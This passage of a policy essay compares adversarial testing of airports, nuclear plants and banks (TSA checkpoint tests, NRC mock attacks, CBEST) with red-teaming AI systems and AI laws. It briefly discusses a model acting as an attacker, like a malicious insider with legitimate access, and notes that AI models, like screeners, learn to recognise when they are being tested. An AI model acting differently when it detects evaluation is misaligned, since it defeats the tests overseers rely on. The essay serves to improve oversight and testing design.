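The TSA also had trouble with its own tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared identical checkpoint tests run by local airport staff and by headquarters, and found that screeners did better in the local ones, probably because they knew they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

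The TSA was slow to fix vulnerabilities. Its inspection office had submitted nine to a new process for fixing them since 2015, but by September 2018 none had been formally resolved. In some cases it took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. According to GAO, the TSA later concluded that its test results were too unreliable for national analysis and replaced the system in 2020.

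The most recent case, from 2025, is worse. The inspector general's testers found a weakness in airport screening, apparently related to a new policy that lets passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the final report, the inspector general still hadn't received the required response.

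The department and the TSA say they have taken all the recommended steps. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that they also cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the policy is safe. The public can learn almost nothing about the policy's safety from the number of tests without their results.

Nuclear plants may have done better than airports partly because the NRC can order a plant to shut down, while an inspector general can only recommend changes to the TSA. Screeners may also have a harder job, because they have to stay alert through thousands of harmless bags, while guards at a plant can train for one kind of emergency.

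### Does arguing against a plan improve it?

Adversarial tests of banks, plants and airports examine something that already exists, while policy red-teaming examines a draft. The closest evidence on policy red-teaming comes from psychology experiments on structured opposition.

In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Groups in which some members had to attack the proposals as devil's advocates made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. This may help explain why organisations dislike red teams even when they are useful.

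The opposition may work better if it is sincere. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed with the majority than when someone only played devil's advocate. This favours asking opponents of a draft AI law to challenge it over assigning the task to a colleague who helped write it.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Deborah Mitchell and colleagues showed in 1989 that people give fuller explanations of an event when told it has definitely happened than when told it is only possible. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins, a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than an ordinary critique did.

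Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't show that the plan got better. The exercises were also short, and the participants had little at stake. The results are a reason to spend an afternoon on a premortem before a bill goes to a vote, but not to expect much from it if the sponsors have already made a deal.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

CBEST could apply almost unchanged to an AI company's ordinary computer network. The 2025 tests mostly imitated hostile states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, who might also try to steal a model's weights. Testers can look up these attackers' past methods in a public catalogue.

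Attacks on the model itself are harder to plan for because people are still discovering new ones. Planners have even less information when the model is the attacker. The closest equivalent in CBEST is the malicious insider, who already has legitimate access and knows some of the defences. A developer could give testers the same access as one of its coding agents and see how far they get. This would test the company's controls without anyone having to guess the model's goals.

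AI also changes faster than a bank's network. The network changes all the time, but last year's test is still fairly relevant to it. If an AI developer releases a model every four months and undergoes a test every three years, eight out of nine models will never be tested. For AI, a new model or a large increase in a model's access should trigger a test, regardless of when the last one took place.

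Banks also have a supervisor that is used to giving them orders. Most AI developers don't, although the EU's AI Office now has considerable powers over developers that sell in the EU. Companies may welcome such a supervisor more than one would expect. Martin recalls that around 2018 British telecoms companies asked the government to turn its security requests into legal requirements. Their boards were reluctant to approve expensive measures unless the law required them and competitors had to pay as well. AI developers racing one another have the same problem.

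Several features of the older schemes seem worth copying:

- *Independent choice of attackers.* In CBEST an outside company writes the scenarios. An AI developer that writes its own can leave out the attacks it fears most.
- *Secrecy.* Airport screeners learned to recognise the test bag, much as AI models learn to recognise a test. The TSA could detect the problem because two teams ran the same test and got different results. AI evaluators could likewise compare a developer's own tests with an outsider's.
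- *Normal defences.* Testers should attack the safeguards that users will actually get, and the developer should have to keep any improvement it makes for the test.
- *Supervised repairs.* After a CBEST test a regulator oversees the firm's repairs, whereas AI developers mostly vouch for their own.
- *Rotation of testers.* New testers bring new methods, which matters even more for AI because a single participant can discover a whole family of attacks.
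- *Lighter tests for smaller firms.* UK regulators added a simpler scheme in 2024 for a wider range of financial firms. A start-up that builds on someone else's model could have a similar option.
- *Published results.* The NRC publishes how many exercises failed each year and keeps the details secret. AI regulators could do the same, which would make progress easier to judge than CBEST's lists of common weaknesses do.

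An AI regulator that published failure rates should expect developers to object, as nuclear plant operators did in 1998. Writing the tests into law would only partly protect them. A law Congress passed in 2005 still requires mock attacks on nuclear plants, but the NRC has decided that watching operators test their own plants will be enough.
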